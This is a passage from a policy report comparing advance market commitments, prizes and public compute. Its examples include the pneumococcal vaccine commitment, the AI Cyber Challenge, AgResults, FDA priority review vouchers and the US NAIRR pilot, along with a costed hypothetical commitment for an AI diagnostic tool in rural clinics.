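| Countries | 73 countries below an income limit; each needed 70% coverage with an older childhood vaccine |
| Companies | Any manufacturer that accepted the terms and had an eligible vaccine |
| Standard | A WHO product profile, with an independent committee to judge each vaccine |
| Supply | A ten-year promise to provide part of a target of 200 million doses a year |
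| Price | No more than $3.50 a dose |
| Subsidy | Another $3.50 a dose until the company's share of the fund ran out |

Gavi's *1st supply agreements* gives the details of each contract. In March 2010 the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) promised 30 million doses a year for ten years. That was 15% of the yearly target, so it earned 15% of the fund:

- Doses promised: 30 million × 10 = 300 million
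- Subsidy: 15% × $1.5 billion = $225 million
- Doses with the subsidy: $225 million ÷ $3.50 = 64 million, or 21% of the total
- Sales at the capped price: 300 million × $3.50 = $1.05 billion
- Total revenue: $1.275 billion, or $4.25 a dose

GSK later cut its price to $3.05, so it will earn somewhat less. At 30 million doses a year, the subsidy would run out in just over two years. Receiving the subsidy early let the company recover its investment sooner, while the price cap still applied for the rest of the ten years.

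Companies were guaranteed only a small part of the $1.275 billion. The standard terms committed UNICEF to buy 20% of a year's supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For GSK that came to 13.5 million of the 300 million doses, and the rest depended on countries asking for the vaccine. The AMC therefore protected companies against low prices much better than against low demand. Gavi's final evaluation found that Gavi's demand forecasts had been too optimistic and that manufacturers had lost some confidence as a result.

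### How fast the vaccine spread

Vaccines usually reach poor countries long after rich ones. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation for Gavi, found that the delay was one year for the two vaccines in the AMC, compared with nine years for an earlier pneumococcal vaccine and eight for the vaccine against Hib, another cause of meningitis. In the first six years, 53 Gavi countries introduced the new pneumococcal vaccines, while 19 introduced the Hib vaccine and 19 the rotavirus vaccine over similar periods.

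The most careful comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which protects against severe diarrhoea and which Gavi bought around the same time without an AMC. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, divided each vaccine's coverage in Gavi countries by its coverage worldwide. This ratio reached 1 almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. They then multiplied each year's gap between the two ratios by global pneumococcal coverage and by the number of infants in Gavi countries. By this measure, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine.

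The rotavirus vaccine is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without the AMC. Pneumococcus kills more children than rotavirus, and health agencies had campaigned for the pneumococcal vaccine before the AMC began. By March 2015, Gavi had also spent $1.184 billion of its ordinary funds on the pneumococcal vaccine, more than the $851 million the AMC had paid out. Boston Consulting Group concluded that the results could not be credited to the AMC alone. Gavi's final evaluation, which also used the Hib and human papillomavirus vaccines as comparisons, found that the AMC sped up uptake but that demand might have been high without it.

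The evidence on supply is better, since Boston Consulting Group confirmed that GSK and Pfizer expanded their factories more than they had already planned to in response to the AMC. Pneumococcal vaccine was still in short supply, but Kremer and colleagues report that rotavirus vaccine was even scarcer.

### How many deaths it prevented

Estimates of the vaccine's benefits have fallen a long way. The original aim was to prevent 7 million child deaths by 2030, according to *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), a review by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). In 2015 Boston Consulting Group expected just over 3 million. *Re-evaluating the impact and cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal conjugate vaccine introduction* (Chen, Ang and colleagues, 2024) puts the latest figure at 697,000, even though its model covers 112 countries instead of Gavi's 73. The uncertainty range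 is 359,000 to 1.04 million. Newer studies estimate far fewer child deaths from pneumococcal disease than earlier ones did, and Chen's model allows for other strains of the bacterium to replace those the vaccine prevents.

Supporters of the AMC often say that it has already saved 700,000 lives, a figure that Kremer and colleagues gave in 2020. Chen's estimate is similar in total, at 697,000 lives saved, but 517,000 of those fall between 2020 and 2030, which leaves about 180,000 for the years before.

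All these figures compare the vaccine with no vaccine, so they don't measure what the AMC added. As a crude estimate, if the vaccine prevented 180,000 deaths among at least 150 million vaccinated children, it prevented about one death for every 830 children. At that rate, vaccinating the 67 million extra children in the rotavirus comparison prevented roughly 80,000 deaths. The true number could easily be half or double that, but it is probably far below 700,000.

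### The vaccines were already close to completion

Critics say the AMC rewarded companies for research they had already done. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, though it missed some strains common in poor countries. GSK and Pfizer were both in late-stage trials of better versions when donors chose the disease. Boston Consulting Group replies that the designers knew this and mainly wanted to increase supply.

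That is a fair defence of the spending, but it means the AMC can't show whether such commitments lead companies to invent things. Works in Progress' *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024) credits the AMC with speeding up the vaccine's development and distribution by five years. That figure matches the rotavirus comparison, which is only about coverage. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the AMC sped up the development of new vaccines, though it did encourage existing suppliers to produce multi-dose vials, which cost less and take up less space in clinic refrigerators. The one new supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in late 2019 after also receiving push funding from the Gates Foundation.

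### Whether donors paid too much

MSF argues that the donors negotiated without knowing what the vaccine cost to make, and that companies might have accepted less than $3.50. Kremer and colleagues reply that manufacturing cost is the wrong test, because a company may also have to pay for new capacity and may fear that richer countries will demand the same low price. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose.

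They add that offering too little is a worse mistake than offering too much, because children go without the vaccine if companies refuse. In an online appendix, Kremer, Levin and colleagues compared the $3.50 price with a price of $2, which would save $1.50 a dose for other health programmes. They assumed that a dose provides 0.063 years of healthy life and calculated how likely a refusal would have to be to outweigh the saving. The threshold is 5.4% if other programmes can provide a healthy year for $500, and 25% if they can do it for $150.

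This defence looks weaker now. Suppose a dose does only a quarter as much good, in line with the gap between 700,000 deaths and 180,000. With other programmes costing $500 per healthy year, donors should then have tried the $2 price unless the chance of refusal was above about 35%. Kremer and colleagues think at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both companies kept supplying as prices fell to around $3.

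### Too few companies and too little supply

Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. The Serum Institute got $75 million. Its executive director said he had long expected most of the money to go to large drug companies, "with maybe a few crumbs left for us". MSF also objects that the AMC did nothing to help manufacturers in developing countries acquire the technology.

UNICEF had held back part of the fund to try to attract a third company. Boston Consulting Group found that GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they might have because UNICEF didn't award contracts for all the doses it expected to need. According to MSF, the shortages reached 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 and delayed the vaccine in 23 countries, and about 26 million children were born without access to it.

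When the Serum Institute finally entered, it charged $2 a dose, compared with Pfizer's $2.90. Gavi countries used roughly 160 million doses in 2016, and at that volume the lower price would save $144 million a year. Competition may have been worth waiting for, but nobody knows whether the reserved money persuaded the Serum Institute to enter. It had started developing its vaccine anyway, and it could expect to sell outside the AMC.

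### Products close to completion and distant ones

In Kremer and colleagues' model, the best design depends on how far a product is from completion. When a vaccine is nearly ready, the company has already spent most of its research money, so the donor needs to pay for production capacity, and linking the subsidy to a supply promise is a good way to do that. The donor can also describe the product precisely at this stage. But the company knows its production costs better than the donor, so the donor will probably overpay somewhat.

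A product that is far from ready needs a larger subsidy because the research still has to be done. The company developing it knows less about its eventual costs, which makes overpaying less of a problem. But the donor can't foresee every way a product might meet the written standard and still be useless. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes. They therefore want the receiving country to pay a small part of the price. If the country doesn't want the product, no sale takes place and the donor pays nothing.

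Reserving money for later entrants, so that there is more than one supplier, reduces the reward for being first. This does little harm when two vaccines are nearly finished, but it could stop anyone from starting on one that is still years away.

Kremer and colleagues think commitments for products that are far from ready could do more good, but politics favours those that are nearly ready. Companies with a nearly finished product lobby for it, and politicians want results while they are still in office.

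### COVID-19 vaccines and carbon removal

In 2020 the American government's Operation Warp Speed guaranteed purchases of 900 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines. Its contract with Pfizer promised $2 billion for 100 million doses, or $20 a dose, if regulators approved the vaccine. Companies feared that a rival would finish first and take the market, and the purchase orders reduced that risk. Vaccines arrived within a year, but the orders were only part of the reason. Demand was already enormous, and the government also paid some companies in advance for research and factories.

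Frontier, a fund that the payments company Stripe and other firms launched in 2022, promised to spend $925 million on removing carbon dioxide from the air. It wanted methods that could store carbon for more than 1,000 years, eventually cost less than $100 a ton, and remove over half a billion tons a year. One of Frontier's founders, writing in Works in Progress, reports that 71% of the founders of its latest group of suppliers said the launch had influenced their decision to start a company. These suppliers had an obvious reason to please Frontier, though the survey was anonymous.

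Frontier's main weakness is that nobody has to buy carbon removal once Frontier's money runs out. Its founder admits that without new government policies, it could be "a bridge to nowhere". Gavi, by contrast, was ready to keep buying pneumococcal vaccine at the capped price.

### A commitment for an AI diagnostic aid

*Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes commitments for quantum computing and for the infrastructure that self-driving cars need. Self-driving cars run on AI, but the brief doesn't propose a commitment for an AI model. The most relevant idea is in its quantum computing proposal, where the government would promise a total sum and an industry body would revise the specifications and prices each year.

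A tool for rural clinics is a good test of how an AI commitment might work. In many clinics a nurse sees children with a fever or cough, and the nearest doctor is hours away. An AI tool could ask about symptoms, count the child's breaths from a video, and advise the nurse to treat the child at home, give an antibiotic or send the child to hospital. The terms and costs below are invented:

| Term | AI commitment |
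|---|---|
| Standard | Refers at least 95% of children who need hospital care and at most 15% of those who don't; works offline on a cheap phone in local languages |
| Verification | A yearly test on 10,000 new cases that developers haven't seen, and a trial in working clinics |
| Fund | $60 million for a target of 40 million consultations a year |
| Price | No more than $0.20 per consultation, including $0.05 from the health ministry |
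| Subsidy | Another $1 per consultation until the developer's share runs out |
| End date | Three years to meet the standard, then five years of supply |

A developer that promises 10 million consultations a year gets a quarter of the fund, or $15 million. Over five years it also earns $10 million at the capped price. Suppose the tool costs $2.5 million to run over that period and $12 million to develop, including local data and trials. The developer makes a profit of $10.5 million. Without the commitment, the ministry could wait until the tool existed and then offer six cents per consultation, one cent more than it costs to run. The developer would recover only $500,000 of its $12 million.

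The commitment also does well on the three tests in Works in Progress. Developers are unsure whether anyone will pay, the funder can describe the product without knowing who should build it, and the tool needs support until ordinary buyers can take over. At 20 cents each, 40 million consultations a year would cost $8 million, an amount ministries and aid agencies could plausibly afford.

Verification would be affordable but would take a lot of work. If 5% of children need hospital care, 10,000 cases would include 500 such children, and a measured rate of 95% among those children would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. With 2,000 cases, the margin would be about four points. Paying three doctors $10 each per case to review all 10,000 cases would cost $300,000 a year. Someone would also have to collect the cases and find out what happened to the children who went home.

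### Copying costs almost nothing

The pneumococcal vaccine commitment worked best at getting companies to build factories. A software developer hardly needs factories, because it can serve 40 million consultations almost as easily as 10 million. Its supply is limited by the work of training health workers, fixing phones and answering questions, so the developer's supply commitment should cover those services in named districts.

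Because copying is cheap, the developer could also profit from cheating. Each consultation costs it five cents and brings in $1.20, so it gains if nurses use the tool unnecessarily or record consultations with children who don't exist. The ministry's five-cent payment is too small to prevent this. The funder could audit clinics or pay a fixed yearly fee, as England does for antibiotics, but a fixed fee would give the developer less reason to get nurses to use the tool.

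A rival could also train a cheaper model on the tool's answers after the first developer has paid for the trials. Reserving money for later entrants would make this worse, so the funder should probably give most of the money to whoever passes first.

### Models age within months

A vaccine can stay almost unchanged for ten years, but an AI developer may retire a model before a one-year clinical trial of it has ended. The contract should therefore be for a service that meets the standard, and each new version should pass the test on unseen cases before clinics receive it.

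Deciding when to raise the standard is harder. If it never rises, children in the fifth year may get worse advice than the technology allows. But a funder that can raise it at will can demand more after the developer has spent its $12 million, and the hold-up problem returns. The yearly revisions in the Belfer Center's proposal carry this risk. The contract could limit in advance how far the standard can rise, or the funder could apply a higher standard only to money it hasn't yet promised.

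### General models may meet the standard unaided

The most serious problem seems to be that the fund might pay for progress that would have happened anyway. The error rate of OpenAI's models on exam questions in Yoruba halved in about a year without any special commitment. If an ordinary model could pass the clinic test two years from now, the fund might pay $15 million for very little. Pneumococcal donors faced a similar objection, but they could see which vaccines were in late-stage trials. Nobody can predict as clearly what the next general model will be able to do.

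The funder could test leading general models regularly and cancel the commitment once one passes. That protects the donors by moving the risk to the developer. Without cancellation, the developer expects $22.5 million above its running costs. If the chance of cancellation before it earns anything is 40%, the expected amount falls to $13.5 million, only $1.5 million more than the $12 million it has to spend. At 50%, the expected amount is $11.25 million, less than the developer has to spend, so it won't start.

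It would be better to honour signed contracts and offer less money in new ones. A general model that passes the test still has to work offline, succeed in a clinical trial and reach the nurses, and companies may not do that work for free. But that work costs less than developing a new tool, so a smaller subsidy would be enough.

### Developers may tune to the test

Unlike a vaccine, an AI tool can be trained on cases that resemble its test. The tool might then pass and still fail with malnourished children, or in a district the test left out. Testing on new cases each year reduces this problem if the cases come from many places. The funder could also send staff to check on a random sample of children sent home on the tool's advice, and withhold payment if too many had needed a hospital.

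The health ministry's small payment is less useful for an AI tool than it would be for a vaccine against a disease that no longer exists, because the ministry can tell whether nurses like the tool but can't easily tell whether its advice is right. The funder therefore has to pay for good test cases itself, preferably before it announces the commitment. The first round of testing would show how close existing models are to the standard, and so how much to offer, if anything.

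## Prizes and vouchers, from tropical medicines to software security

A prize pays for a technical achievement, whether or not anyone uses it. The pneumococcal vaccine commitment, by contrast, paid out only as countries took doses. A prize is simpler to run and can help where the eventual users have no money, but the funder may pay for a winning entry that nobody uses.

Open-source software seems well suited to a prize. Anyone can copy the code for free, which makes it close to a public good, and banks, hospitals and phone makers build on it. Volunteers maintain much of it, and each company that depends on it has a reason to leave the security checks to others. In 2023 the Pentagon's DARPA and ARPA-H launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source code without human help.

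### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

The prizes came to $29.5 million, according to DARPA's *AIxCC*, a summary of the programme:

| Stage | Prizes |
|---|---|
| Early awards to small firms | $7 million, at $1 million each |
| Semifinal in August 2024, with 42 teams | $2 million to each of the top seven |
| Final in August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |

Teams had to release their systems as open source to accept the money, a condition that DARPA (2024) set out at the semifinal.

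The main study of the contest is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which members of several teams wrote with the organisers. In the final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours on copies of 24 real programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that no language model could have seen the answers in training. Each team received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit.

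| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof that a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| Working repair | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| Report linking the evidence about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points reflected how much of a software developer's time a submission would save or waste. A last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. A team also lost 6% of its points for a task if half its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong. Theori, which came third, would have come second and won $1.5 million more without the deductions for wrong submissions.

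### What the systems found and what it cost

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal, the rates were 37% and 25%. Zhang and colleagues also count 25 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the systems repaired 12 of them.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Most of that gap came from reliability. Three rival systems stopped working properly partway through, two probably because one very large program filled their disks and the third because it ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues later tested some standard techniques on the same flaws and concluded that a system using only those techniques could have finished in the top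 three if it had run reliably.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives as the cost of one successful submission, out of total spending of $359,000. That implies roughly 2,400 successful submissions for 79 distinct flaws, planted or real, so most submissions repeated others. The average cost per distinct flaw was about $4,500. Running a single system would have cost less, since seven systems searched for the same flaws, but neither average includes two years of engineers' pay.

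### Repairs that pass every test and are still wrong

A computer can check that a repaired program runs, passes its existing tests and no longer crashes on the input that exposed the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents and had experts read the repairs that passed all of these checks. Between 38% and 46% of those repairs were wrong. One repair stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along edges. Others put a limit on a loop that ran forever instead of correcting the mistake that caused it. The more accurate contest systems got about 16–21% of their repairs wrong.

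Some of the real flaws didn't matter to the software's maintainers. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that outside engineers reproduced 27 possible flaws from the final, but that some fell outside what the projects treat as security problems. For example, Apache POI's documentation tells users to expect errors of any type when it processes a document, so causing one doesn't reveal anything its maintainers want to fix. The contest could score a crash automatically, but only the maintainers could judge whether it put anyone at risk.

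### Whether maintainers use the winning systems

All seven teams released their code, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) called the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the contest's cloud computers, which the organisers then shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 cloud machines and could not examine a new project without its old setup. Chin and colleagues belong to the winning team and were proposing a solution, a common framework that runs the systems on an ordinary computer. "Largely unusable" is a little strong, since their own comparison shows that four of the seven teams had already released a simpler version or instructions for running the system locally.

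DARPA and ARPA-H had anticipated part of this problem. After the final, they offered finalists another $1.4 million for fixing flaws in important software, up to $10,000 per team per project. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has since taken in the new framework. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Team Atlanta used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects. Another finalist found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and Woeste says maintainers had already fixed 36 of them.

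The prize has made some widely used software safer, mostly because the contestants kept running their own systems and sending in the results. Few maintainers seem to run the systems themselves. Operators of power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure have been slower still. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, and that getting permission was the biggest obstacle.

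### General models caught up within months

In February 2026, members of the winning team gave the planted flaws to ten combinations of ordinary coding agents and language models, with no special instructions. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combination repaired about 45 of the 63 correctly, compared with 33 for a 2025 agent. All seven contest systems together had repaired 43. This comparison favours the ordinary agents, because they received the crash report and the input that caused the crash, while the contest systems usually had to find these themselves. At least 20% of the repairs that passed the tests were wrong.

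General models have also become very good at finding software flaws. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) dates the leap in their coding ability to late 2025, a few months after the final. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that one of the company's models had found 948 flaws in Linux and written repairs for them for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

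Researchers at Trail of Bits, who have a stake in the answer because they built one of the contest systems, reply that those systems are cheaper and that a company can spend $50,000 or more on a general model and learn little. The contest systems run on commercial language models, so they improve when those models do. About 94% of the finalists' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. But better models need less of the software that the teams built around them. The prize probably brought forward automatic repair of open-source code by less than a year.

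Maintainers now get more security reports than they can handle. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70, according to Poireault (2026) in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

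Companies have begun to help with the backlog. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. OpenAI has a scheme for open-source projects called Patch the Planet (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). Anthropic sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Paying maintainers to review repairs, a form of push funding, would probably do more now than another prize for finding flaws, which would add little.

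### AgResults and payment for adoption

AgResults paid only after farmers had adopted a technology, to avoid rewarding products that no one used. Four governments and the Gates Foundation set it up after a 2010 meeting of the G20, and by 2021 it had grown to $152 million. It usually offered companies a fixed sum for each unit of progress rather than one large prize. In Nigeria, for example, maize traders earned $18.75 for every ton they collected from smallholders who had treated their crop against aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer (Narayan and Geyer, 2022, *Can results-based prizes to private sector incentivize technology adoption by farmers?*).

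| Project | Technology | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Treatment against aflatoxin | A niche market formed and farmers earned more from maize |
| Kenya | Better grain storage | More farmers used it, with little effect on income |
| Uganda | Better legume seed | Ended early |
| Zambia | Maize rich in vitamin A | Ended early |
| Vietnam | Rice growing with lower emissions | Yields 14% higher among 18,878 farmers |

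The Kenyan companies did what AgResults paid them to do, but farmers hardly benefited. *Evaluator Lessons Learned 4* (Ness-Edelstein, Mainville and colleagues, 2020) found that the contest created a market for storage and increased its use, but had small effects on income. The project cost $39 per farmer reached, while the average storage device cost about $2.50. Giving devices away would have been much cheaper, but might not have left behind shops that sell them.

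Farmers in Nigeria gained more income, an estimated $134 each. But they learned little about the treatment's full health benefits, a large part of the reason for promoting it. The income estimate is also uncertain, because the evaluators chose the comparison farmers after the project had begun.

*An evaluation framework and empirical evidence on the effect of pay-for-results programs* attributes the two failures to conditions the companies couldn't change. Uganda had no effective system for certifying seed, so a company selling good seed couldn't stop others from selling bad seed under copied labels. In Zambia, the government was heavily involved in the market for ordinary white maize, which made vitamin-rich maize a poor investment. No company earned the prizes, but AgResults still had to pay to run the contests. Across the four African projects, management cost about as much as the prizes.

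In Vietnam, farmers liked the new methods but told evaluators they would keep using them only if the support continued (Abt Global, 2022). A prize that pays for adoption therefore rewards use during the contest, and that use may not continue afterward.

### Vouchers for tropical medicines

The American priority review voucher is a non-cash government prize. A company that wins FDA approval for a drug or vaccine against a listed tropical disease receives the right to a faster review of any other drug. The voucher shortens the FDA's usual target for a decision from about ten months to about six. The company can use the voucher or sell it.

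Suppose a company expects a new heart drug to bring in $1.5 billion a year, half of it profit. If a voucher gets the drug to market four months sooner, the company makes an extra $250 million in profit, because the patent expires on the same date either way. The company would pay somewhat less than that for the voucher, because it must also pay the FDA a fee and the drug might fail its review. RAPS, a society for specialists in drug regulation, notes that Novartis used a voucher on Ilaris without success.

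The Danish company Bavarian Nordic sold a tropical disease voucher for $160 million in 2025, according to Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising*. A separate programme awards vouchers for rare childhood diseases, which buyers can use in the same way. Between January and April 2026, companies announced sales of these vouchers for $200 million (BioSpace), $205 million (Global Genes' *Cyprium to Sell PRV for $205 Million*, 2026) and $180 million (BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal*, 2026).

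A company starting research today would discount these large rewards heavily. If it expects a $160 million voucher in 12 years and could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the voucher is worth about $51 million to it now. Adjusting for the 7.9% chance that a drug entering human trials wins approval lowers the value to $4 million, and the voucher is worth even less for a drug that hasn't reached trials. For a drug two years from approval with a 60% chance of success, the same voucher is worth $79 million. The programme therefore probably does more to encourage companies to finish late-stage drugs than to start new research.

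Nina Jain and colleagues found in 2017 that the number of treatments for tropical diseases entering human trials had not increased after the voucher programme began. In a 2019 study of the vouchers for childhood diseases, Thomas Hwang and colleagues also found no increase in drugs starting trials, but drugs already in early trials became more likely to advance. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2020 that the few existing studies had found little or no effect on drug development, although the companies it interviewed said that vouchers had influenced their decisions. One clear success is moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness. An Australian non-profit raised money from investors who expected a voucher, and used it to complete the drug's development.

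Some winners met the rules without doing anything new. Novartis received a voucher in 2009 for the malaria drug Coartem, which patients in Africa had been taking for years. In 2017 Congress responded by requiring new clinical studies from the applicant. It still doesn't require a winner to supply the drug to poor countries or to sell it there at a price they can afford. The voucher's value also doesn't depend on how many people the drug helps.

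Congress created the tropical programme in 2007 without an end date. The childhood programme lapsed in late 2024, and Congress revived it in February 2026 until at least 2029. Its renewal should lower the price of each voucher by putting more of them on the market, so the reward for a malaria drug depends partly on what Congress decides about unrelated childhood diseases. Prices have stayed above $150 million so far.

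### What a good prize needs

A funder has to be able to define success in a way that is hard to satisfy with useless work. DARPA's planted flaws were a good solution because only the organisers knew the answers. Having experts review a random sample of the repairs would have improved the test further.

Entrants also have to cover their own costs until they win. Divided equally among 42 teams, DARPA's $29.5 million would have come to about $700,000 each, enough to employ perhaps two engineers for the two years. Universities and established security firms could afford to enter because they already had money for salaries, and they had other reasons to take part. DARPA (2023) added the early $1 million awards for small firms. By the end of the semifinal, DARPA had awarded $21 million, or 71% of the money, so most of it did not depend on the final results. Paying many entrants in proportion to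 their results also makes entering less risky than offering a single large prize does.

Finally, someone has to be ready to use the winning system. DARPA could have given points for running on a single ordinary computer, or asked a few maintainers to try each system before awarding the last of the money. The same approach could help check published research. A funder could plant errors in papers, pay for software that finds them without raising too many false alarms, and get several journals to agree beforehand to try the winner. For the clinic tool, a purchase commitment would probably still be better, because almost all of its value depends on nurses using it well.

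## Public compute for research

Public compute is computing capacity that a government pays for and allots to researchers or firms by criteria other than price. It is a form of push funding, so it lowers the cost of a project without creating a buyer for the result. For example, the hypothetical tool for a hundred million poor farmers would lose its developer $30 million. If computing makes up $5 million of the cost, free machine time cuts that loss to $25 million, and the developer still won't build the tool.

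Free computing can do more for university researchers, who don't need to sell anything. If a grant already pays their salaries, a few thousand hours on a fast machine may be all they lack. But someone else then has to turn the published result into a product or service.

### The US National AI Research Resource

A 2020 law set up a task force to plan a shared national resource for AI research, and the task force's final report of January 2023 proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. That October, President Biden ordered the National Science Foundation (NSF) to start a pilot within 90 days. It opened in January 2024, as Bates recounts in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combined time on supercomputers that the government already funded with gifts from companies. NSF lists these contributions,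 among others:

| Donor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million, including $24 million of cloud computing |
| Microsoft | $20 million of cloud credits |
| Voltage Park, a cloud company | One million hours on H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million of model credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects, and up to $250,000 for minority-serving colleges |
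| Anthropic | Model access for ten researchers working on climate change |

Companies can stop donating computing to researchers. By January 2026, the cloud services that Nvidia, Amazon and Google had donated to the NAIRR Pilot were all "on pause" (Dahan, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). Nvidia's had been the largest gift of computing.

The government-funded machines on Dahan's list have about 1,360 H100s or similar chips in total, some of which other research programmes also use. Voltage Park's million hours would keep that many chips busy for a month. The list also includes more than 800 chips of types Nvidia introduced in 2017 and 2018.

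### Who gets the computing time

The pilot started with 35 projects in May 2024. NSF's director said then that reviewers had approved 50 projects but there weren't enough resources for them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. By April 2025, NSF had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, Antypas reported in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025). By September 2026, the total was over 800, according to NSF.

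The April 2025 figures mean that at most 58% of requests had succeeded, but they count projects rather than hours, and researchers whose projects are approved can get less time than they requested. Canada's figures show a greater shortage. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs a similar national service, awarded 31% of the time researchers requested on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Applicants who expect a cut may ask for more than they need, so the true shortage is probably smaller than this figure suggests.

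An American applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers judge it. A committee with members from every organisation that supplies computing then matches successful projects to machines. The work must involve AI, the whole team must be based in the United States, and the results must be open. Projects must use their computing time within 12 months.

Dahan gives six criteria for research proposals: fit with the programme's focus areas, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the resources, the team's experience, and a justified estimate of the computing required. Reviewers don't have to ask how many people the result would help or whether a company would do the work anyway. One focus area covers the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI, and the others mostly cover methods, tools and training.

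Official articles and talks, including NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* and Atkins, Miller and Cuma (2026), in *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*, describe at least 20 distinct research projects:

| Field | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health and biology | 6 | Planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer, forecasting Alzheimer's disease, modelling proteins |
| Security and reliability of AI | 6 | Hidden flaws in AI-written code, detecting faked audio |
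| Other science and engineering | 4 | Battery materials, a test of how AI handles knots |
| Farming and environment | 3 | Identifying American crop pests, a national model of water flows |
| Education | 1 | Science videos for deaf students |

About half of these 20 projects seem to be work that the market neglects. Nobody can easily sell a national water model or a general finding about why AI systems fail, and deaf students are a small market. Battery materials, protein design and Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, already attract a lot of private money. None of the 20 is aimed at a tropical disease, a staple crop of poor farmers or an African language. These examples are a rough guide to the programme, since officials choose ones that make it look good. A project in a profitable field can also produce open data or methods that no company would release.

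*NAIRR at 2 years* emphasises American leadership in AI and innovations that "strengthen U.S. economic competitiveness". The pilot was never meant to address poverty abroad. Officials who have to show gains in competitiveness have good reason to approve projects in drug design or chips, which investors also like. A programme with that aim may therefore add to what the market already does instead of filling gaps.

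### A permanent programme without a budget

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run the permanent programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education* (Apon, 2026) describes it as a five-year award, which works out to $7 million a year. The money pays for coordination, user support and a web portal, and would buy very little computing.

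Other budgets pay for new machines. NSF is funding a $457 million facility in Texas whose main computer, Horizon, should have 100 times the AI capability of NSF's largest system in 2024. States are also building machines. University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) calls the one belonging to New York's Empire AI consortium the most powerful academic research computer in the country.

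By June 2026, the full House Science Committee had passed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish NAIRR in law, according to its *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). When members of Congress reintroduced the bill in 2025, the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) objected that it authorised no particular level of funding and relied on private support. If Congress provided no money, NSF would have to fund NAIRR with money from other research.

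### Britain, the European Union and India

Other governments have bought or rented more chips than the American pilot offers. The British, European and Indian figures are for late 2025:

| Programme | Main capacity | Price | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR pilot | About 1,360 H100-class chips, plus gifts | Free | Researchers and teachers, with a few exceptions for firms | University research and teaching |
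| UK AI Research Resource | About 5,400 H100-class chips in Bristol, plus a smaller machine in Cambridge | Free | Researchers and small firms | Science, AI safety and British AI companies |
| EU AI factories | About 24,000 H100-class chips in the German supercomputer JUPITER, plus machines at other sites | Free for most research and small firms | Researchers, start-ups and industry | Science and European AI companies |
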